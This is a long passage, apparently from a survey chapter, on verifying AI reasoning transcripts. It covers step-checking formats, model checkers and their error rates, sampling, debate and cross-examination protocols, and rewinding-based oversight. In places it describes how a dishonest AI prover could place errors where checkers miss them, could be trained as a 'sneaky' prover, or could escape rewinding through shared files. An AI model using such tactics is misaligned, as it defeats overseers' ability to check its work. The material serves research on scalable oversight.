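- **DEDUCE** draws a logical conclusion and names the rule it uses. The rule may be modus ponens (from "if A then B" and A, infer B), conjunction or transitivity. A fourth option, "direct deduction", is for anything that doesn't fit these patterns.
- **CONCLUDE** states the final answer.

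Two models produce this record. The first reads only the question and lists its facts, assumptions, goal and constraints. The second reads that list and the reasoning, then translates the steps. The tasks are separate because a model that has read the reasoning might leave out a condition that the reasoning ignores. Suppose the clinic's grant applied only to bills under $8,000, and the reasoning ignored this limit. That mistake couldn't lead the first model to omit the limit from its list, because the first model never sees the reasoning.

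The protection is only partial because the second model is instructed to add any further assumptions that the reasoning uses. The reasoning can't easily remove a constraint, but it can introduce a convenient assumption. A later model audit checks whether each assumption is consistent with the problem, which is a weaker requirement than that it follow from the problem.

A program then checks that each step has the necessary fields and cites only earlier steps. It tests the constraints it can run, some after every step and others only at the end. For a COMPUTE step, it evaluates the formula and compares the result with the stated value, which would catch the clinic's slip of 286 doses. A model judges each DEDUCE step separately, using the premises and the named rule. It also judges any constraints stated only in words. Finally, a model decides whether the answer follows from all the claims,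 assuming they are true.

*Grading the Graders* (2026) calls this kind of recalculation "silver ground truth" because it verifies the computation but not the answer. As with the arithmetic graphs described earlier, a wrong formula can still pass.

Zhong and colleagues used VeryTrace to improve answers. When a record failed, the model received a list of the faults and tried again, up to five times. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking solved with no checking, with VeryTrace and with two earlier methods. One is Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions to test its own draft. The other is Natural Program, the numbered format described earlier.

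| Task | No checking | Chain-of-Verification | Natural Program | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 83 | 87 | 83 | 90 |
| Robot planning on a grid | 60 | 70 | 68 | 89 |
| CLUTRR (working out family relationships) | 36 | 70 | 58 | 70 |

The gain on planning is large and was measured over 300 trials. AIME has only 30 problems, and the improvement there comes from two of them. On CLUTRR, which tests reasoning about family relationships, VeryTrace did no better than Chain-of-Verification, probably because there was little for a program to check. A program handled only 3% of the calculation checks on CLUTRR, compared with 81% on AIME, and a model did the rest.

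Weaker models also improved; Llama 3.3 70B, for example, went from 9% to 36% on planning. But the stronger Qwen model did all the translating and auditing, so Llama may have benefited from Qwen's hints as well as from the format.

Replacing the program's calculation and constraint checks with model judgements lowered accuracy from 90% to 83% on AIME, from 91% to 84% on medium-sized planning grids and from 82% to 77% on large ones. Accuracy barely changed on small grids and family relationships. Removing the separate reading of the question led to one fewer correct answer on AIME and lowered accuracy by about six percentage points on small planning grids, but raised it by about one point on family relationships.

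None of this directly measures how well VeryTrace tells good reasoning from bad. The researchers tested that on school problems from ProcessBench, a collection of model-written math solutions in which people marked the first mistake. VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. Its arithmetic should be close to perfect, so most of its wrong verdicts presumably came from the translation and the audits.

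### Models as checkers

A model can also check steps without a formal record, and the best recent models do this well on easy material. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged 200 ProcessBench solutions to school and competition problems. In the 100 flawed solutions, it found the exact faulty step in 85 and was within one step of it in 94. It correctly passed 97 of the 100 sound solutions. However, it was given a reference solution and the right answer, and an auditor rarely has either.

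The harder problems in *Hard2Verify* come from recent mathematical olympiads, and the checkers had no such help. *Hard2Verify* tested 29 checkers and reported *balanced accuracy*, the average of a checker's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on incorrect ones. GPT-5 was the best at judging individual steps, scoring 86.5%. It scored 70.6% when it had to name the first faulty step in a solution or report that there was none.

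The lower figure is closer to what an auditor needs. *Hard2Verify* counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, so a checker that tested only local validity would lose points for approving steps with inherited errors. This doesn't apply to the first faulty step, because there is no earlier mistake for it to inherit.

Models newer than GPT-5 probably do better on these problems, but locating mistakes remains hard in other tasks. *CatchBench* (2026) tested whether models could identify the decisive mistake in failed runs by AI agents. GPT-5.5 picked the right step 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so between 45% and 50% of the time. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence. Besides checking steps, they also had to work out which of several mistakes made the run fail.

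Checkers differ in the kind of mistake they make. The scores in *Hard2Verify* imply that Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 10% of incorrect ones, so its approval was weak evidence that a step was correct. Claude Sonnet 4 was also lenient, and seems to have caught fewer than half of the incorrect steps. Yet in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 recognised only 27 of 103 correct proofs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 91. Anyone who relies on a model as a checker should therefore measure how often it accepts incorrect work and how often it rejects correct work, using material like their own.

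Verdicts can also change from one run to the next. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared four open models with two leading commercial ones on human-graded proofs. The smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to 25% less consistent. A set of prompts, each aimed at a particular weakness, made Qwen3.5-35B perform as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that a smaller model can check a proof better when given several narrow questions than when given one general request to grade it.

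It helps to check a step's facts and its logic separately. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures. In the paper's main dataset of 1,002 answers by older models, 85% of the logical steps were correct, but only 200 answers were correct throughout. Many of the stated facts had no support in the Wikipedia passages the researchers retrieved. Even so, the checkers they tested had particular trouble judging the logical steps. The human labels are also open to dispute, since annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

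### Removing the evidence for a step

A model may approve a claim because it sounds true, whether or not the cited evidence supports it. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, test for this by hiding the evidence. The reasoning model cites passages for each claim. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the text supports the claim, first with the full text visible and then with the cited passages blacked out. The probability should fall if the verifier was relying on those passages.

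The comparison uses a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, in bits:

D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Let p₁ be the verifier's probability with the evidence, p₀ its probability without the evidence, and c the reasoning model's stated confidence. A step passes if D(p₁, p₀) ≥ D(c, p₀).

Step 4 of the clinic's bill cites the text of the grant. If the model claims 90% confidence in this step, and the verifier gives it 95% with the grant's text and 10% with that text blacked out, the evidence supplies 2.9 bits and the claim requires 2.5, so the step passes. If the step cited an irrelevant paragraph instead, the verifier would still give 95% with that paragraph blacked out, so the evidence would supply 0 bits and the step would fail.

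Usually, though, p₀ is lower than both p₁ and c, and removing the evidence doesn't affect the verdict. D(a, b) grows as a rises above b, so the step passes exactly when p₁ is at least c, which is just a threshold on the verifier's confidence. Removing the evidence matters mainly for claims that look well supported without it. The formula also doesn't distinguish a rise in confidence from a fall, so anyone who uses it should require p₁ to be higher than p₀. Otherwise a passage that counts strongly against a claim could help it pass.

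The researchers tried the test on small models, using a fixed threshold of 75% for c. In an artificial task, Mistral 7B had to recall a value across roughly 2,000 tokens of filler. Its answers were right in 99.5% of the records that passed and 64% of those that failed. On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B was right in 83% of the records that passed and 62% of those that failed. But only 21% of records passed, so nearly three-quarters of its right answers came from records that failed. The verifier's average probability without evidence was about 4% on QuALITY, which suggests that its confidence with the evidence decided most verdicts.

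Karim and colleagues point out that a record can pass even if the model made up the reasoning after choosing its answer. The test does add some protection against decorative citations.

### Checking whether the answer follows from the reasoning

People who review safety tests often have only the finished transcripts, with no list of dependencies. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) checks only the link between the reasoning and the final answer in these transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 reads each transcript and looks for six problems. The reasoning may be missing, contradict itself, make no sense, point to a different answer, raise concerns that the answer ignores, or be too thin to have produced the answer. If a model calculated that the clinic pays $3,280 and then answered $8,280, the scanner should flag the mismatch, but it wouldn't look for a mistake in the calculation of $3,280.

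Santano tested the scanner on 60 transcripts, many of which contained problems she had planted by hand. When it flagged a transcript, it was right 96% of the time, and it found 71% of the problems. It didn't correctly identify any of the five transcripts whose reasoning contradicted itself.

The scanner then read transcripts of three models taking safety tests and flagged 0% to 26% of them, depending on the model and the test. The rate was highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about which stage of an AI model's development a text came from. In one case, Gemini's reasoning ended by concluding that the text was part of an evaluation, but it answered that the text came from pretraining, the first stage of training.

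That example looks like a real inconsistency, but the overall rates are harder to interpret. The most common complaint about Gemini on this test was that its reasoning was too thin, but Google provides only a summary of that reasoning, and summaries tend to look thin. Many of the flagged DeepSeek transcripts contained no real reasoning. The rates therefore partly reflect how much reasoning each model wrote out and how much each company made available.

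### People with diagnostic tools

People can judge steps that no program can run, but long records tire them. In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks*, experienced users complained that reasoning records were too long and repetitive, and that corrections and abrupt jumps made it hard to connect conclusions with their premises.

ReasonDiag is a tool designed to help with this. It splits a record into sentences, picks out those with a checkable claim, and finds the premises of each. It looks up factual claims on the web and uses Z3 to check the logic. The user then sees a diagram of the record with suspicious steps in red and lines leading to the later steps they affect. Clicking a step shows its premises or the evidence for and against it.

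Most of the automatic part's flags are false alarms. In a test on 13 long records with 1,171 checkable sentences, it found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right. One likely reason for the tool's false alarms is that it treats even a small unstated assumption as a logical error, and *VeriCoT* found that hardly any ordinary reasoning passes without added premises. The researchers accept the false alarms because a person can dismiss them, whereas finding a missed error means searching the whole record.

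Sixteen people tried the tool on two records. A mathematics student followed the red lines back from the wrong answer of a 97-step calculation to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column but had not reduced the thousands digit. Another participant, working on a baseball question, noticed that the model had first recalled a statistic with "I'm not sure" and later treated it as established without finding new evidence.

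The participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. All of them used it, so the ratings don't show whether they found more errors than they would have by reading the plain text. Some struggled with the diagram when many lines crossed, and one said that working out the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning.

### How many false alarms to expect

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms in a long transcript. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 steps, and exactly one of them is invalid. The checker catches an invalid step 90% of the time and wrongly flags a valid one 1% of the time. On average it will flag 999 × 0.01, or about 10, valid steps, so any particular flag has only about an 8% chance of being right.

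The checker is still useful to a human reviewer, who has about 11 steps to read instead of 1,000. But we can't reject every transcript that has a flag. If the checker's mistakes are independent of each other, a completely valid transcript of 1,000 steps has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 23,000, of getting no flags. For 90% of valid transcripts of that length to get no flags, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 9,500.

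A second checker with the same error rates can help. If it checks only the steps the first one flagged, the expected number of false alarms drops from 10 to 0.1, but the chance of catching the bad step falls to 81%. If both check every step and a flag from either counts, the chance of catching the bad step rises to 99%, with about 20 false alarms. These figures again assume the checkers make independent mistakes. Two runs of the same model are likely to miss the same things, so the real benefit would be smaller.

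Actual error rates can be much higher than 1%. GPT-5's scores in *Hard2Verify* imply that it was right about 94% of the time on either correct or incorrect steps, and about 79% of the time on the other kind. It would wrongly flag roughly 60 of 1,000 correct steps of similar difficulty if the 94% applies to correct steps, or roughly 210 if the 79% does.

This is a strong reason to let a program check as many steps as possible, since it almost never gets a sum like 240 plus 36 wrong. If a program could check 800 of the 1,000 steps, a model with a 1% false-alarm rate would check only the remaining 200 and wrongly flag about 2 steps instead of 10. Any mistakes in translating the steps for the program would add to these errors.

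The 90% detection rate is also an average over the mistakes in some test set. If developers train a model against a checker, the model may learn to make the mistakes that the checker misses. OpenAI trained its "sneaky" provers to do this, and the detection rate against such a prover could be far below 90%.

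## Choosing which steps to check

Even with a perfect step checker, the verifier has to consider how long checking takes. Suppose a transcript has 10,000 steps. A program can check 9,000 of them with little effort, but an expert needs two minutes for each of the other 1,000, or more than 33 hours in total. The verifier can have the expert check all 1,000, check a random sample of steps, or have an opponent point to a step that looks wrong.

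### Random sampling

If one step in 10,000 is faulty, a verifier who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. With k faulty steps, the chance that q random checks miss them all is about (1 − k/10,000)^q. The table shows the chance of finding at least one faulty step, assuming the verifier makes no mistakes.

| Faulty steps in 10,000 | 100 steps checked | 300 steps checked | 1,000 steps checked |
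|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 100 | 64% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Checking a sample of steps gives a good estimate of how often a model makes a faulty step, but it is a poor way to establish that an output is right, because one faulty step can make the output wrong. Later steps that inherit the error pass a local check, so a long calculation can contain thousands of wrong entries and only one step that such a check would catch.

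The verifier could favour steps that many later steps depend on, which may help catch accidental errors. But this doesn't help against a prover who knows the method and wants to hide an error. If the verifier checks 100 of 10,000 steps, a step's chance of being checked averages 1%, however the verifier chooses. At least one step must therefore have a chance of 1% or less, and the prover can put the error there.

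### What the PCP theorem would add

Sampling would work if a single error showed up in many places. For ordinary computations, the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem guarantees an encoding with this property. It covers any problem whose solutions a computer can verify in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) explain that such a solution can be efficiently encoded so that a verifier can test it by reading just three randomly chosen bits. One test may miss a false claim, but each repetition makes a miss less likely.

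A simple code illustrates how this is possible. For every subset of positions in a string of bits, the code records whether the number of 1s in that subset is odd or even. A three-bit string has eight subsets, so its encoding has eight bits. Changing one bit of the string changes the entry for every subset that contains it, which is half of the entries. The encodings of any two different strings differ in at least half their positions, so a few random samples will probably reveal the difference.

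The verifier can also read three bits to test whether somebody really used this code. It picks two subsets at random and reads their entries. These two entries determine what the entry should be for the set of positions that belong to exactly one of the subsets, and the verifier reads that third entry to see if it matches. This code is far too long for practical use, since encoding 20 bits takes more than a million entries. Proofs of the theorem use shorter codes and add tests of whether the encoded steps follow the machine's rules.

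Those extra tests need a formula for every step, and an oracle's answers don't have one. Suppose a prover claims that an even number of a contract's 10,000 clauses are ambiguous, but it has misreported a human reader's judgement on one clause. If it does everything else correctly and encodes the result faithfully, the encoded record is consistent and passes every test, even though the answer is wrong. Only someone who asks a reader about that clause can expose the error, and a verifier who samples 100 clauses has a 1% chance of picking it.

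Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that can consult a black box, or oracle, such as human judgement. The same is true of IP = PSPACE, which shows that a verifier with little time can check very long computations by questioning one powerful prover. Complexity theorists say that a result *relativizes* if it holds for every possible oracle. According to Chen and colleagues in *How to Avoid Debate*, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers this property essential for any such result meant to help with AI safety.

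### Halving the computation

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids the problem by adding a second model that tries to show that the prover is wrong. This follows a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei for AI safety through debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. The original theory let both debaters use unlimited computing power. The 2023 paper instead requires that the honest side can win with about as much work as the computation takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

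The two basic protocols assume that the oracle always answers the same question the same way. In both, the prover claims that a machine gives a particular output after T steps, and the opponent disputes it. A more complicated protocol deals with uncertain judgements.

One protocol repeatedly halves the disputed stretch of the run, which at first extends from the input to the claimed output. It uses the machine's *configuration*, which is everything needed to continue the run: the contents of the machine's memory, the position of its head and its internal state.

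1. The prover states the configuration halfway through the disputed stretch.
2. The opponent says which half contains a mistake, and that half becomes the disputed stretch.
3. They repeat this until the stretch is a single step.
4. The verifier checks that the prover's configurations are in a valid form and that the last remaining step follows the machine's rules. If that step consults the oracle, the verifier asks the oracle too.

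Each round halves the dispute, so a run of 1,048,576 steps takes 20 rounds.

Suppose the prover's claim is false, so the machine would not get from the start of the stretch to the stated end. Then at least one half is false whatever midpoint the prover states, because two correct halves would make the whole stretch correct. The opponent can find a false half by running the machine from the start of each half. If the opponent chooses a false half in every round, the prover ends up defending a single step that breaks the rules, and the verifier rejects it. If the claim is true, an honest prover states the true midpoints, so every stretch the opponent can choose is correct, including the final step.

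The opponent reruns the whole computation in the first round, half of it in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on, for a total of less than twice the original work. The paper's formal bound for both debaters is O(T log T), where the extra log T factor accounts for tracking positions in memory.

The verifier's time is O(S log T), where S is the amount of memory the machine uses and T is the number of steps. If a configuration has 1,000 symbols, the verifier reads about 20,000 symbols to settle a dispute about a million-step computation. This is much less work than checking every step, but the advantage shrinks as the memory grows. A model that reviews 200 medical studies and keeps their full text in memory would have to include all of it in every configuration. The halving procedure can also settle disputes over whether a computer ran a model correctly.

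### Cross-examination

In the other protocol, the prover writes out the whole transcript, the opponent names one step, and the verifier reads only that step and its dependencies. The verifier therefore doesn't have to read configurations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues classify this protocol as *cross-examination*.

Here is how it would go with the faulty version of the clinic's bill:

1. The prover claims that the clinic pays $3,580 and writes out all five steps, including 286 doses in step 2 and a cost of $8,580 in step 3.
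2. The opponent works out the bill for itself and compares the two versions. They first differ at step 2, so it names that step and its dependencies, which are the 240 patients and the 36 second doses from step 1.
3. The verifier reads 240, 36 and 286, finds that the first two add up to 276, and rejects the claim.

The verifier never looks at the price, the grant or the final figure. If the mistake had been in step 4, the verifier would have had to read the grant and judge its wording, but that would still be only one judgement, even in a transcript with a thousand such steps.

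The opponent can always safely name the first entry that differs from the true transcript. If it instead named step 3, which only inherits the error, the verifier would side with the prover. If the prover is honest, every step passes.

In the paper's version, the opponent also tells the verifier which entries the step depends on. For a real record, taking the dependencies from the transcript or the machine's rules would be safer. Otherwise, a dishonest opponent could challenge a correct step 2, leave out step 1 and make 276 look unjustified.

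The formal definition also lets the verifier and both debaters question independent copies of the models. This matters when a prover answers questions instead of handing over a written record. After receiving a challenge to step 2, a dishonest prover could change the number of patients who needed a second dose from 36 to 46, which would make 286 correct. A fresh copy can't adjust its answer to fit the challenge because it hasn't received it. With a language model, an operator can get a fresh copy by removing the earlier messages from the model's input.

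Both debaters again need O(T log T) time. The verifier needs O(l log T) time, where l is the length of the longest question to the oracle, and asks the oracle at most a fixed number of questions. The transcript's length affects the verifier's time only because longer transcripts have step numbers with more digits. These bounds don't depend on memory, so this protocol is much better suited to a task such as reviewing 200 studies.

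Cross-examination also works when the model has to come up with a solution itself. The prover writes its solution, such as a research plan, and then a transcript of the checks that show the solution is good. The opponent can challenge any of those checks.

### How many bits the verifier has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the verifier's effort by the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function. This is the smallest number of bits that the verifier must read, from the input and the debate together, to decide the answer correctly. The paper proves that if a circuit of s gates, each combining two bits into one, can compute the function, then log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough.

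In the proof, Alice argues that the output is 0 and Bob argues that it is 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then names one gate, which takes log₂(s) bits. The verifier reads his choice and three more bits, which are Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. Bob wins if those values break the gate's rule, or if he named the output gate and Alice wrote 1 there. Otherwise, Alice wins.

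If the true output is 0, Alice can write the true values, and Bob has nothing to point to. If it is 1, Alice must either write 1 at the output gate or write 0 and break a rule somewhere, and Bob can point to either. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the verifier reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits, and doubling the size of the circuit adds one more.

When a circuit is wide and shallow, a different debate lets the verifier read slightly fewer bits than naming a gate does. The two sides start at the output gate and take turns choosing an input to follow, until they reach a single bit of the original input. At an AND gate, Alice picks an input that she says is 0, and at an OR gate, Bob picks one that he says is 1. The verifier reads these choices and the final input bit, which add up to at most one bit more than the circuit's depth. But for a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000,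 that could be 1,001 bits.

If a function depends on all n bits of its input, the number of bits a verifier must read grows at least logarithmically with n. A verifier that reads ℓ bits can choose each position based on the bits it has already read, but there are fewer than 2^ℓ positions it could read across all possible values of those bits. These positions must include all n input bits, so ℓ must be at least log₂(n), which is about 20 for a million-bit input. A verifier that makes random choices and has an error rate of up to one third must still read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits.

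Cross-examination can even shorten the judge's own deliberation. If the judge would normally read a long debate and do a long calculation to decide who won, Alice can write out that calculation instead, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that the number of bits the judge reads only has to grow logarithmically for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. These problems make up the class PSPACE/poly, which is roughly what a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and some fixed advice for each input length.

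They present the result as strong theoretical support for debate as a way to save human effort. It does show that *finding* the disputed step can be very cheap for the verifier. But the count leaves out most of what a real debate would cost:

- Alice still has to write a million gate values so that the verifier can read 23 bits, and Bob has to find the error among them.
- Both debaters have unlimited computing power in this model.
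- The model has no oracle for human judgement. The verifier in the clinic example may need only a few bits to find out that the dispute is about step 4, but then somebody has to read the grant. A page of 3,000 characters takes up about 24,000 bits in a common encoding.
- Everyone knows the circuit. If the verifier is itself a language model, the debaters may not be able to make use of its structure in this way.

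Brown-Cohen and colleagues list these drawbacks as subjects for further work, along with whether debates between real language models would scale the same way.

### What the opponent has to be able to do

In the proofs, an honest opponent finds the error by running the computation itself. The verifier saves a great deal of work, but the debaters together run the computation at least twice. If the transcript contains judgements, the opponent also has to know how the verifier's experts would answer every question. The 2023 paper acknowledges that assuming models can predict these answers so accurately may overestimate their abilities.

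Today's models are far from this standard. In *CatchBench*, the best ones picked out the decisive mistake in failed agent runs about half the time or slightly less. An opponent that did as well on a transcript of 10,000 steps would still be at least 45 times as likely to find a single faulty step as a verifier who checks 100 at random. The verifier could also let the opponent name ten or twenty suspicious steps instead of one. But these figures come from mistakes nobody tried to hide, and some arguments are so obfuscated that even a capable opponent can't find the flaw.

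The opponent also needs an incentive to find the error, so developers would train the two models against each other, with one gaining whenever the other loses. Chen and colleagues object that this requires suitable incentives, two models with equal abilities, and at least one that tells the truth. They worry most about the last requirement, because it assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in every setting. Two copies of the same model may also miss the same error.

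This problem becomes more serious after training. During training, people answer the verifier's questions to the oracle. The 2023 paper proposes running the debate without human feedback once the system is in use, and trusting the prover's output unless the opponent objects. An opponent that has stopped looking for errors would then have the same effect as one that looked and found nothing. An operator could test for this by occasionally planting errors, although the opponent might be better at finding planted errors than real ones.

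A dishonest opponent can cause trouble too if the checker is unreliable. If a checker would wrongly reject 1% of valid steps, a correct transcript of 10,000 steps contains about 100 that it would reject, and the opponent needs to find only one of them to win. A dishonest prover can likewise put its error where the checker is likely to miss it. In a talk on the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem that debaters could exploit biased human judges. Arithmetic steps don't have this weakness if a program checks them.

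Finally, debate and similar protocols need a transcript that people could check in full if they had enough time. A model may recognise a disease in a scan without being able to list steps that a doctor could follow. Debate can reduce the number of steps a doctor has to check, but it can't supply missing steps.

### A single prover

At the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Chen, Kalai and Xi presented a method that doesn't need the opponent. A single prover does the computation and then answers the verifier's questions. This can't work for every computation with an oracle. If the output depends on every one of the oracle's answers, as in the example of the 10,000 clauses, an efficient verifier can't know which answer to check. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan gave a general proof of this impossibility in 2025. Chen and colleagues therefore consider two special cases, one where the computation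 tolerates some wrong answers and one where the oracle has a simple mathematical structure.

A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If ε = 1% and the computation uses 10,000 answers, a prover has to falsify more than 100 of them to get a false output. Random sampling is then useful, since checking 300 answers would find at least one of 100 false ones about 95% of the time.

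The verifier still has to make sure that the ordinary steps are correct and that the prover doesn't change its answers after seeing which ones the verifier picks. The most efficient protocol for robust computations does this with cryptography:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a *commitment* to this list, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the contents.
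2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint, and that the computation produces the claimed output when it uses the answers on that list.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, which is 200 if ε is 1%. The prover reveals them and proves that they belong to the committed list.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle itself and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

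If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance that all the samples miss them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. Repeating the protocol reduces this chance further. The number of questions depends only on ε, so it doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

This protocol is secure only if the prover cannot break the cryptography, for example by finding two lists with the same fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give versions that remain secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the verifier has to do more work. If some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, the number of questions the verifier asks also grows with the number of layers of dependence.

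They argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people are the oracle, because human judgement is fallible and a conclusion that would change if a few answers did doesn't mean much. They also suggest that many tasks can be made robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

That works well for some tasks, such as an average rating or a vote, but not for a contract in which every clause has to be sound. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, nine people judge each one, and the contract passes only if a majority approves each clause. Five false answers out of 9,000 can change the result, so the computation tolerates only four. The protocol would need 2 × 9,000/4 = 4,500 samples, whereas asking one person about each clause would take 1,000 questions. The clinic's bill has the same problem on a small scale, because a single judgement decides whether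 the clinic pays $3,280 or $8,280.

In the second case, the computation doesn't have to tolerate any wrong answers, but the oracle must be expressible as a low-degree polynomial. Such polynomials spread errors out much as the codes behind the PCP theorem do. Two different degree-100 polynomials in one variable can agree at no more than 100 points, so if the verifier compares them at a random point out of a million, it has at least a 99.99% chance of detecting a difference.

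The prover here commits to one polynomial, G, that encodes all its queries to the oracle O, and another, F, that encodes the answers. It proves that the computation gives the claimed output with those queries and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, asks the prover for G(u) and F(u), and queries the oracle to check that F(u) = O(G(u)). The verifier needs only this one query, however many the computation made.

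G(u) usually falls between the original questions, where only the polynomial defines an answer. A standard method extends a database to such points, but someone the verifier trusts has to supply the extra values. It isn't obvious how to ask a lawyer for a judgement at a point between two clauses. Chen and colleagues see this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

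### Rewinding the prover

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, remove the cryptography from the protocol for robust computations. Their version uses the fact that people who oversee an AI model often control the computer it runs on. These overseers can save the model's state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask it something else, and the model has no memory of the first question.

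Restoring the prover to a saved state can replace a commitment. The prover computes an encoded version of its transcript but doesn't send it. The verifier then saves the prover's state and restores it before each question about the encoding. Each answer can depend only on the saved state and the current question, so the prover can't adjust one answer to fit another, just as if it had written down the whole encoding in advance.

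As in the PCP theorem, the encoding lets the verifier check the ordinary steps by reading a few entries. The verifier also samples on the order of 1/ε of the oracle's answers and checks them directly. It must process a description of the computation once beforehand, but can reuse that work for any number of inputs.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that takes six pixels of an image and estimates whether they come from a given digit. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote. Its median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32, so changing up to about 30% of the votes would not have changed the result.

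As the number of votes grew from 256 to about 67 million, the median number of questions the verifier asked the oracle stayed between 74 and 80. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. For small computations, the verifier took much longer to run the protocol than to count the votes. The two took the same time at about seven million votes, and at 67 million the protocol took 12% as long as counting. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct calculation. The oracle's answers came from a table the researchers had prepared in advance, so the protocol would save more with an oracle that is slow or expensive.

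The test shows that the protocol runs, but only on a very easy case. The researchers selected images for which the vote was robust, and they note that a verifier could estimate a majority without a prover by sampling about 80 votes itself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to decide what to ask next, which the experiment did not test.

Rewinding also has to erase all information the prover could retain from earlier questions. If a model can write to a shared file or message another system, it can save information about those questions outside the state being rewound, and the guarantee no longer holds.

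## Checking steps that rest on human judgement

Step 4 of the clinic's bill depends on whether the grant's wording covers second doses, and competent readers may disagree. Suppose the grant pays for "a course of treatment". Out of 100 experienced grant administrators, 70 might think this includes a second dose and 30 might not. If a verifier asks one of them, whether the step is accepted will depend partly on which one was asked.

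Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) handle this with a *stochastic oracle*, which answers yes to a given question with a fixed probability, in this case 70%. Each query gets a fresh answer, as if the verifier asked a randomly chosen administrator each time. The final figure is therefore random too, and the clinic pays $3,280 in 70% of runs and $8,280 in the rest.

A yes-or-no claim counts as true if the computation outputs yes at least two-thirds of the time, and as false if it does so at most one-third of the time. "The clinic pays $3,280" therefore counts as true if the computation outputs yes 70% of the time. If the administrators were evenly split, the claim would count as neither true nor false, and the method would guarantee nothing about it.

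The prover's job at step 4 also changes from writing "yes" to stating how likely a reader is to say yes.

### How small misstatements add up

If the prover states 71% at step 4 instead of 70%, the clinic's chance of paying the lower amount also looks one percentage point higher. That does little harm, but a long transcript can contain thousands of such judgements.

Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and passes only if a reader approves every one of them. If readers approve each clause with probability 99.89%, the contract passes about 33% of the time, so the claim that it passes is false. A prover can make the pass rate look like 90% by overstating each clause's probability by a tenth of a percentage point, to 99.99%. To catch one of these misstatements, a verifier would have to notice that 10,000 readings of a clause produce about 11 objections instead of 1.

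In general, errors of around 1/T in each of T steps can change the final probability substantially. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict their result to computations that limit this effect. Let M be the computation, O the actual readers, and O′ any other set of readers. M is *K-Lipschitz* at O if, for every input and every O′,

|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| ≤ K × the largest value of |P(O says yes to z) − P(O′ says yes to z)| over all questions z.

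If the probability of a yes to each question changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of a yes at the end changes by at most K points. The clinic's bill has a K of 1, because the output has the same probability of a yes as the only uncertain step. For the contract, K is more than 570, since a change of 0.1 points per clause moved the result by 57 points. Any computation of T steps meets the condition if K is about as large as T, so the condition is useful only when K is much smaller than T.

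K also depends on how close the case is. Suppose 1,000 readers vote on one question and the majority wins. If 90% of readers would say yes, only a big change in their opinions could alter the result, and K is about 2.3. If opinion is so evenly balanced that repeating the vote would produce a yes majority only two times in three, K is about 25.

The Lipschitz condition limits the effect of slightly shifting all the answers, whereas the ε-robustness that Chen and colleagues assume in their single-prover method limits the effect of completely changing a few of them. The clinic's bill has a K of 1 but isn't robust.

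### The protocol for uncertain judgements

The protocol extends cross-examination, in which the opponent points to one step and the verifier checks only that step. The two sides first set a precision, d, equal to 150K rounded up. They then go through the transcript in order:

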